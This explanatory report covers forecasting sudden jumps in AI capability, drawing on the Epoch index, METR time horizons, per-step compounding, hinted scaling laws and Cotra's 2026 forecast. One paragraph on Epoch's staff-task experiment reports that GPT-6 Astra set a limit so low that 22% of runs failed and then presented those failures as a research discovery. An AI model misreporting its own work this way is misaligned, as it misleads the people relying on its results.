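The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, scores on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI take about 18 months to rise from 10% to 90%.

In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released about two months apart, so the trend would have predicted a gain of a little over 2 points instead of 5. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a 5-point gain takes a model from 50% to 74%, while the trend would have taken it to 62%. This is fast progress, but far short of a move from failure to reliable success. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score within days.

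Even the amount by which Fable 5.2 beat the trend is uncertain, because Epoch AI sometimes revises a model's score when the model hasn't changed. It raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169 points and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. The 3-point revision is about as large as Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

Individual tests moved much faster than the index. At the trend rate, the best models would have gained about 9 index points between March and November 2026. ARC-AGI-3's gain of at least 5.9 log-odds units would then be more than 0.6 per index point, close to the minimum slope for Zero Energy.

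*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem. To call one model a big leap and another a small step, we need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability is known to have this property. The index gives a reasonable ranking and makes benchmarks comparable, but we can't conclude from a steady rise of 14 points a year that usefulness or danger is rising steadily.

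### Why an average can be smooth

A smooth average is compatible with abrupt changes in every task. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks on which a system always fails a task until its capability reaches the task's threshold, and always succeeds after that. The average score is then

average = share of tasks with a threshold at or below C

where C is the system's capability. If the thresholds are evenly spaced from 1 to 100, each unit of capability adds one task. The average rises in a straight line, although every single task jumps from 0% to 100%.

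The slope of the average at any point depends only on how many thresholds lie nearby. If 30 tasks have thresholds between 50 and 52, the average rises by 30 points over that range. Thresholds cluster this way in Fithian's flat region, where tasks of very different lengths become feasible at nearly the same level of capability.

METR's results and Epoch AI's index are therefore evidence against many abilities jumping at once, but not against jumps in particular abilities. The 2026 releases are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra was far better than Sol at Zero Energy but only 4 points better on the general index. It led Fable 5.1 in mathematics by enough to set a record but trailed it by 3 points in software engineering. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the later Fable 5.2 as often working at expert level but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

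### When many tasks wait for one component

The averaging argument depends on the thresholds being spread out. In a composite system, many tasks can fail because the same component is missing, and all of them can start to succeed when it is added.

In the example of the 100 tasks, 40 of them, spread evenly along the scale, might also need a component that the system lacks, such as a reliable memory. When capability reaches 70, the system can do 42 of the other 60 tasks, and it lacks only the memory for a further 28. Adding the memory at that point makes the average jump from 42% to 70%. Adding it when capability was 10 would have raised the average only from 6% to 10%. The jump is larger when the component is added later because by then it is the only thing missing for more tasks.

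Judgement may be one ability that AI systems still lack. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Human graders check the output item by item against the standard for an employee, and a task counts as automated only if the output meets every item. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the items on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

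A month later, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the full standard on any task.

A model that averages 82% but finishes no tasks may still be close to finishing some. If each of 11 tasks had 20 independent items, a model that met 82% of the items would complete 0.2 tasks on average, and one that met 95% would complete 4. Hong and colleagues expect models to succeed at one task after another, and this has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which they removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI drops tasks that models can do, which is partly why no model can do any of those that remain.

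The scores suggest that models can acquire judgement in part, which makes it less likely that the remaining tasks will become solvable all at once. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level on the general index but 17 points apart on the staff tasks, so the stronger model seems to have acquired some of what the weaker one lacks. Judgement may also be many separate skills that share a name.

### Minutes instead of hours

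Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that AI systems are far less capable in real work than the broad measures imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes.

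Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted, even though GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both came out in those months. The change from Sol to Astra took Zero Energy from no successes to complete success, but it produced no comparable leap in OpenAI's everyday research. This is some of the best evidence against a general jump, although only OpenAI can fully check the data.

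The 33-fold gap may be less damaging to METR's measurements than it looks. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length, such as missing background information or lacking access to a system. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of METR's results. If the model also fails 15% of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon becomes 5 times shorter. If it fails 19% this way, the horizon becomes 32 times shorter, and at 20% or more the model has no 80% horizon.

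The missing-component argument applies here too. If one component, such as access to a company's internal records, would prevent all of that 19% of failures, adding it would immediately lengthen the 80% horizon 32-fold but the 50% horizon only 1.7-fold. A company that published both figures before and after adding it could show whether real work is limited by one missing part or by general weakness. If one missing part is the limit, the slow growth that Naam describes is poor evidence about what would happen when someone supplies it.

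### Do crude versions come first?

The usual reply is that important components rarely arrive complete. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people will probably build a slightly worse system with a slightly smaller effect before they build one with a very large effect on the world. In the example of the 100 tasks, a crude memory would arrive before a reliable one. If memory went from useless to perfect while capability rose from 60 to 80, the average would climb from 36% to 80% over those 20 units, nearly four times as fast as before but without a single step of 28 points.

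Developers also gain more from building even a poor version of a missing component when more tasks depend on it, so the largest potential jumps attract the most effort. This argument is weaker when nobody knows what the missing component is, or when a poor version is useless. For example, a memory that inserts false information might be worse than no memory.

People can do the missing part until AI can. If AI does 80% of a job and a person does the rest, each person can finish at most five times as many jobs. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 95% it is twenty. Automating the last part removes the limit, but by then output has already grown a great deal. Christiano makes a similar point about full automation. The change is still abrupt if AI's share jumps from 80% to 100%, or if the work must happen too fast for a person to take part.

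Some past technologies did jump. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined several dozen technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the first nuclear weapons, which greatly increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so there was no crude version with a tenth of the effect. AI Impacts included many of the trends because someone already suspected a jump, so such events are probably rarer among technologies in general.

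### Google DeepMind's assumption in 2026

Shah and colleagues' safety approach for Google DeepMind assumes that general capabilities won't make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. The results of 2026 mostly support this. The general index rose faster than its trend, but the difference was within the range of the index's own revisions, and METR's time horizons kept growing exponentially. Both measures are plotted against time rather than those inputs, so they test the assumption only loosely. A jump relative to compute might not show up if developers spent less on that model, and a jump in the index could simply reflect more spending.

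The approach also works when narrow abilities improve suddenly, as long as a model doesn't go from incapable to reliable in a single step. Zero Energy is the clearest case where that seems to have happened. Hacking is narrow compared with the range of abilities in the index, but it is one of the abilities safety tests are meant to detect. Giving Sol a larger budget, or testing a model between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, might have shown a more gradual improvement.

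OpenAI responded to the danger by giving both GPT-6.2 models its highest rating for cyber risk, tightening the safeguards on the public version, and limiting the more permissive one to approved security users. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September, nearly three months before the institute published its Zero Energy results. A developer who wanted to build protections in advance would have had to base them on Sol, which had solved nothing on that range.

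## Can a jump be predicted from measurements of the parts?

An abrupt change can be predictable, even though the AI Security Institute didn't expect models to solve Zero Energy so soon. If evaluators know how often each step succeeds and how the steps combine, they can calculate the success rate of the whole task in advance.

Suppose a task has 200 independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. Three successive models get 94%, 97% and 98.5% of the steps right, so the error rate halves each time. If it halves again, the next model will get 99.25% right.

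| Model | Per-step success | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 0.0004% |
| Second | 97% | 0.2% |
| Third | 98.5% | 5% |
| Next, as forecast | 99.25% | 22% |
| Next, half a point lower | 98.75% | 8% |
| Next, half a point higher | 99.75% | 61% |

Whole-task tests of the first two models would probably show only failures, but their per-step success rates could already be used to predict the coming rise. The forecast is very sensitive to the per-step rate, however. Over 200 steps, a change of half a percentage point adds or removes one expected mistake, which changes the whole-task success rate by a factor of about 2.7.

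Measuring a success rate of 99.25% per step to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,100 step results. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point takes about 29,000, and would put the forecast task completion rate between 18% and 27%. The forecast also depends on an assumption about how far errors will fall, because the next model can't be measured before it exists. If errors fall by a third instead of a half, the model will complete 13% of tasks, and if they fall by two-thirds, it will complete 37%.

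### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multiplying the success rates of single subtasks predicts success on a chain of them. It had 19 models repair failed requests to simulated online services, for example when a login token had expired, in single subtasks and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If subtasks were independent, it would be expected to complete 35% of the 20-subtask chains. It completed 72.7%, about the rate expected for chains of six independent subtasks.

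Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that result depends on, so agents could skip some of the work. Failures were also concentrated in a few chains. Agents failed 219 times on nine of the eleven longest chains. In 167 of those runs, all on just two chains, the agent did the work correctly but gave an answer that the grader rejected.

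Multiplying success rates can also make a forecast too high. *Benchmarking the Residual* cites a test called ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. For a chain of three bugs, cubing the first rate gives a 20% chance of fixing all three, while cubing the second gives 5%.

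*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures how strongly mistakes cluster. In software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. A forecaster who applied that average to every step would expect 8.6% of 50-step runs to be free of mistakes, but 22% would be.

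For these reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n as only a baseline, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. Wang avoids the problem for the model tested by measuring each step's success rate only in runs that reached that step, but a forecaster still has to predict how those rates will change.

### Counting very rare successes

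Models may score zero on a task for several generations, which leaves a forecaster with no trend to extend. One remedy is to run many more trials. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, researchers applied their repeated-sampling method, PassUntil, with up to 100,000 answers per question. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their formula was

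success = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line against the logarithm of N.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their best method forecast a success rate of 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. That precision was probably partly luck. For a second series of models, trained on a different mix of text, the method forecast 4.40% on HumanEval and the score was 4.28%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, it forecast 0.31% and the score was 0.26%. The errors ranged from 0.05% to 19% of the actual score. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much training compute as the next largest.

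Five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns didn't fit the formula. Progress on them sped up as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the smaller models would have given too low a forecast. The researchers proved that multiplying steps can't cause this speedup. If every step follows the formula, the whole chain improves more slowly than the straight line predicts, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest ones then limit the chain's progress.

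They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. Their only evidence is that a curve based on this idea fits the data better.

Such heavy sampling is usually too expensive for agents, as the costs of OSWorld 2.0 show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a cheaper way to estimate rare events. The method measures the probability of a certain behaviour for each test query, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities. With 100 to 1,000 test queries, it could predict how often a behaviour would occur in wider use even if the behaviour never appeared in the test. However, the forecasts apply only to the same model receiving more queries, not to a stronger model.

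### Why continuous scores may not help

Another remedy is to replace an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, which can rise before there are any full successes. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to study why this often fails on multiple-choice tests.

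The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer is fairly predictable from training compute. In a set of science questions, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

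To forecast a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, one has to forecast the probability it gives each wrong option as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the only other option 1%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The probability of the correct option has tripled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. The same difficulty could arise with an orchestrator, which picks the best tool only if it rates that tool above all the others.

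### Making the task easier

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a particular task, can reveal an ability before the model shows it unaided. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. On four benchmarks, the copies did no better, or barely better, than chance.

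After fine-tuning, success began at a higher training loss, which means in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved the starting point further. The researchers described it with the formula

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which success begins, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. They then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, to forecast when models would succeed without fine-tuning.

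They checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four were within 0.1 nats of the measured loss. The method could forecast about four times ahead in training compute on two benchmarks and about two times ahead on the other two. If developers doubled training compute every nine months, that would give between 8 and 19 months' warning.

An error of 0.1 nats may correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models in the Llama 2 family would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems. The forecast point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, but reaching it would have required growth from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. No larger Llama 2 model exists to test this forecast. The method also predicts only where success begins, not how steeply it will rise, and the researchers warn that it may work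 less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

Giving hints has worked over a much longer range. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution and varied how much they revealed. Even models that scored near zero without help improved smoothly as the hints grew. In its simplest form, their formula is

log-odds of success = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

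where C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the size of the hint, and the three β terms are constants. The version they used for forecasts adds a floor and a ceiling. Since a hint has much the same effect as a larger model, a forecaster can fit the formula to small models with hints, then set H to zero and C to the size of a future model.

In one test, the researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. That model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score. The forecast from an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across five families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

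The thousandfold forecast used an unusual kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced every word. It also depended on averaging several training runs of each size, because training outcomes vary by chance. With only one run per size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues haven't tried hints on agents. They suggest replaying the first part of a successful run and letting the model finish it. The table shows what this could reveal about a 200-step task with independent steps.

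| Steps left to do | Success at 97% per step | Success at 98.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 22% | 47% |
| 20 | 54% | 74% |

The weaker model would probably fail all 50 attempts at the full task, but it would finish the last 20 steps more than half the time. If the steps are independent, the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to the number of steps left, so an evaluator could extrapolate from the short runs to the full task. This method requires a completed run to replay, which a person could provide before any AI system can complete the task.

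### Training loss and general scores

Many forecasts convert training loss, which falls predictably as compute increases, into a benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fluctuated, showed no trend, rose suddenly or fell as models improved. Measuring loss on a different set of texts could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

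The 39% probably understates what forecasters can do, because the test was whether scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose score followed a smooth S-curve could count as irregular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend a model's earlier scores, so no curve has to be chosen in advance. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves.

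Some of the difficulty in predicting a jump comes from the loss measurements. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that loss follows a predictable trend even in models with 4 million parameters, but that researchers can easily miss it. They found an accurate trend when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each model size, but no usable trend with 4 or 16. Even with 256, small errors grew when they extrapolated the trend.

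The step from loss to abilities relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. But developers often change the data between releases, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites cases in which models with almost the same loss performed quite differently.

Researchers can use a general capability score without knowing a model's loss or compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined the results of 77 public models on standard benchmarks. Three underlying scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%.

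The researchers used these scores to forecast performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. When they plotted enough models, the supposed jumps became smooth S-curves, and data from models that did only slightly better than chance was often enough to predict where performance would rise. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

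They also used models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to forecast results on two collections of agent tasks. The forecasts were close, but the test covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 on the other.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. The best method predicted a model's general score from its release date, then converted that into a benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the benchmark score directly from the date. These tests used question-answering benchmarks, and some covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about agents or longer forecasts.

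### What composite systems add

Pimpale and colleagues also showed how much a forecast depends on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts for the start of 2026, 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. The gap between these forecasts is four times the typical error of their best method.

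Developers can replace each component separately, so there are many possible systems to forecast. Four components with three versions each make 81 combinations. An evaluator could start from one system and swap in each alternative version one at a time, which would take only nine tests, including the starting system. But this would miss effects that depend on two changes together, such as the gain from a better tool that only a better orchestrator can use.

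An evaluator needs to know both the tool's strength and the orchestrator's skill at using it to predict those cases, and published tests seldom measure the two together. If a new tool succeeds 95% of the time when used properly, and the orchestrator uses it properly between 40% and 80% of the time, the system will succeed between 38% and 76% of the time. A model's general score may not narrow that range much, since even GPT-5 ranked near the bottom when Zhu and colleagues compared models as orchestrators.

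As Barak argued, evaluators may not know the steps of the hardest tasks. The designers of The Last Ones could list its 32 steps, but nobody knew the steps of a successful attack on Zero Energy until someone found one. Even then, another model might succeed by a different route with different weak points.

Forecasters also have very little public data for relating progress to compute, even before they try to separate a system into components. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined public data on the resources that went into AI systems and on their capabilities, and found only seven systems that appeared in both.

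### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about 5 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

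Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that the forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

A faster smooth trend can explain Cotra's revised forecast without a jump. Starting from Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, METR's three doubling times (196, 131 and 89 days) give horizons of about 20, 40 and 110 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's first forecast is close to the slowest trend, and the second is close to the fastest.

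The estimate for Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to show which trend was right. On a steady path to 24 hours, a model released on the same day would have had a horizon of about 6.5 hours, which is within METR's wide range for Opus 4.6. Cotra also made the revision because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and because agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

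Measurements of later models could in principle distinguish a jump from a faster trend. If Opus 4.6 was a one-off jump to 12 hours and growth then returned to a doubling every 196 days, the horizon would be about 40 hours at the end of 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would be over 150 hours by then.

METR's original tasks can't reliably separate these cases, because both horizons are far above the tasks' 16-hour limit. Like METR, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves models above that limit out of its trend line. Most of the range Cotra thought likely in January is also above 16 hours, so the original tasks can't properly score that forecast either. METR's November update used longer tasks and found continued exponential growth, which fits a faster trend better than a single leap, but the update covers only some abilities.

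*BRIDGE* (2026) partly checks the earlier trend. It estimates the length of tasks from the models' results instead of timing people on each one, and it also finds steady exponential growth, doubling about every six months.

Cotra describes one way a composite system could still exceed the trend. People usually split a year-long project into smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, an orchestrator might split up much longer projects and give each piece to a different agent. A year of 2,000 working hours contains 25 such pieces. If agents completed each piece 90% of the time, all 25 would succeed 7% of the time. At 99% per piece, all 25 would succeed 78% of the time. A forecaster who knew those rates could predict the change, but one who only extended the trend for single agents would miss it.

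Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because the pieces of a real project depend on each other. Splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. In that case, the forecast would depend mainly on how long a planning task the orchestrator can complete, and testing the agents that do the pieces wouldn't measure that.
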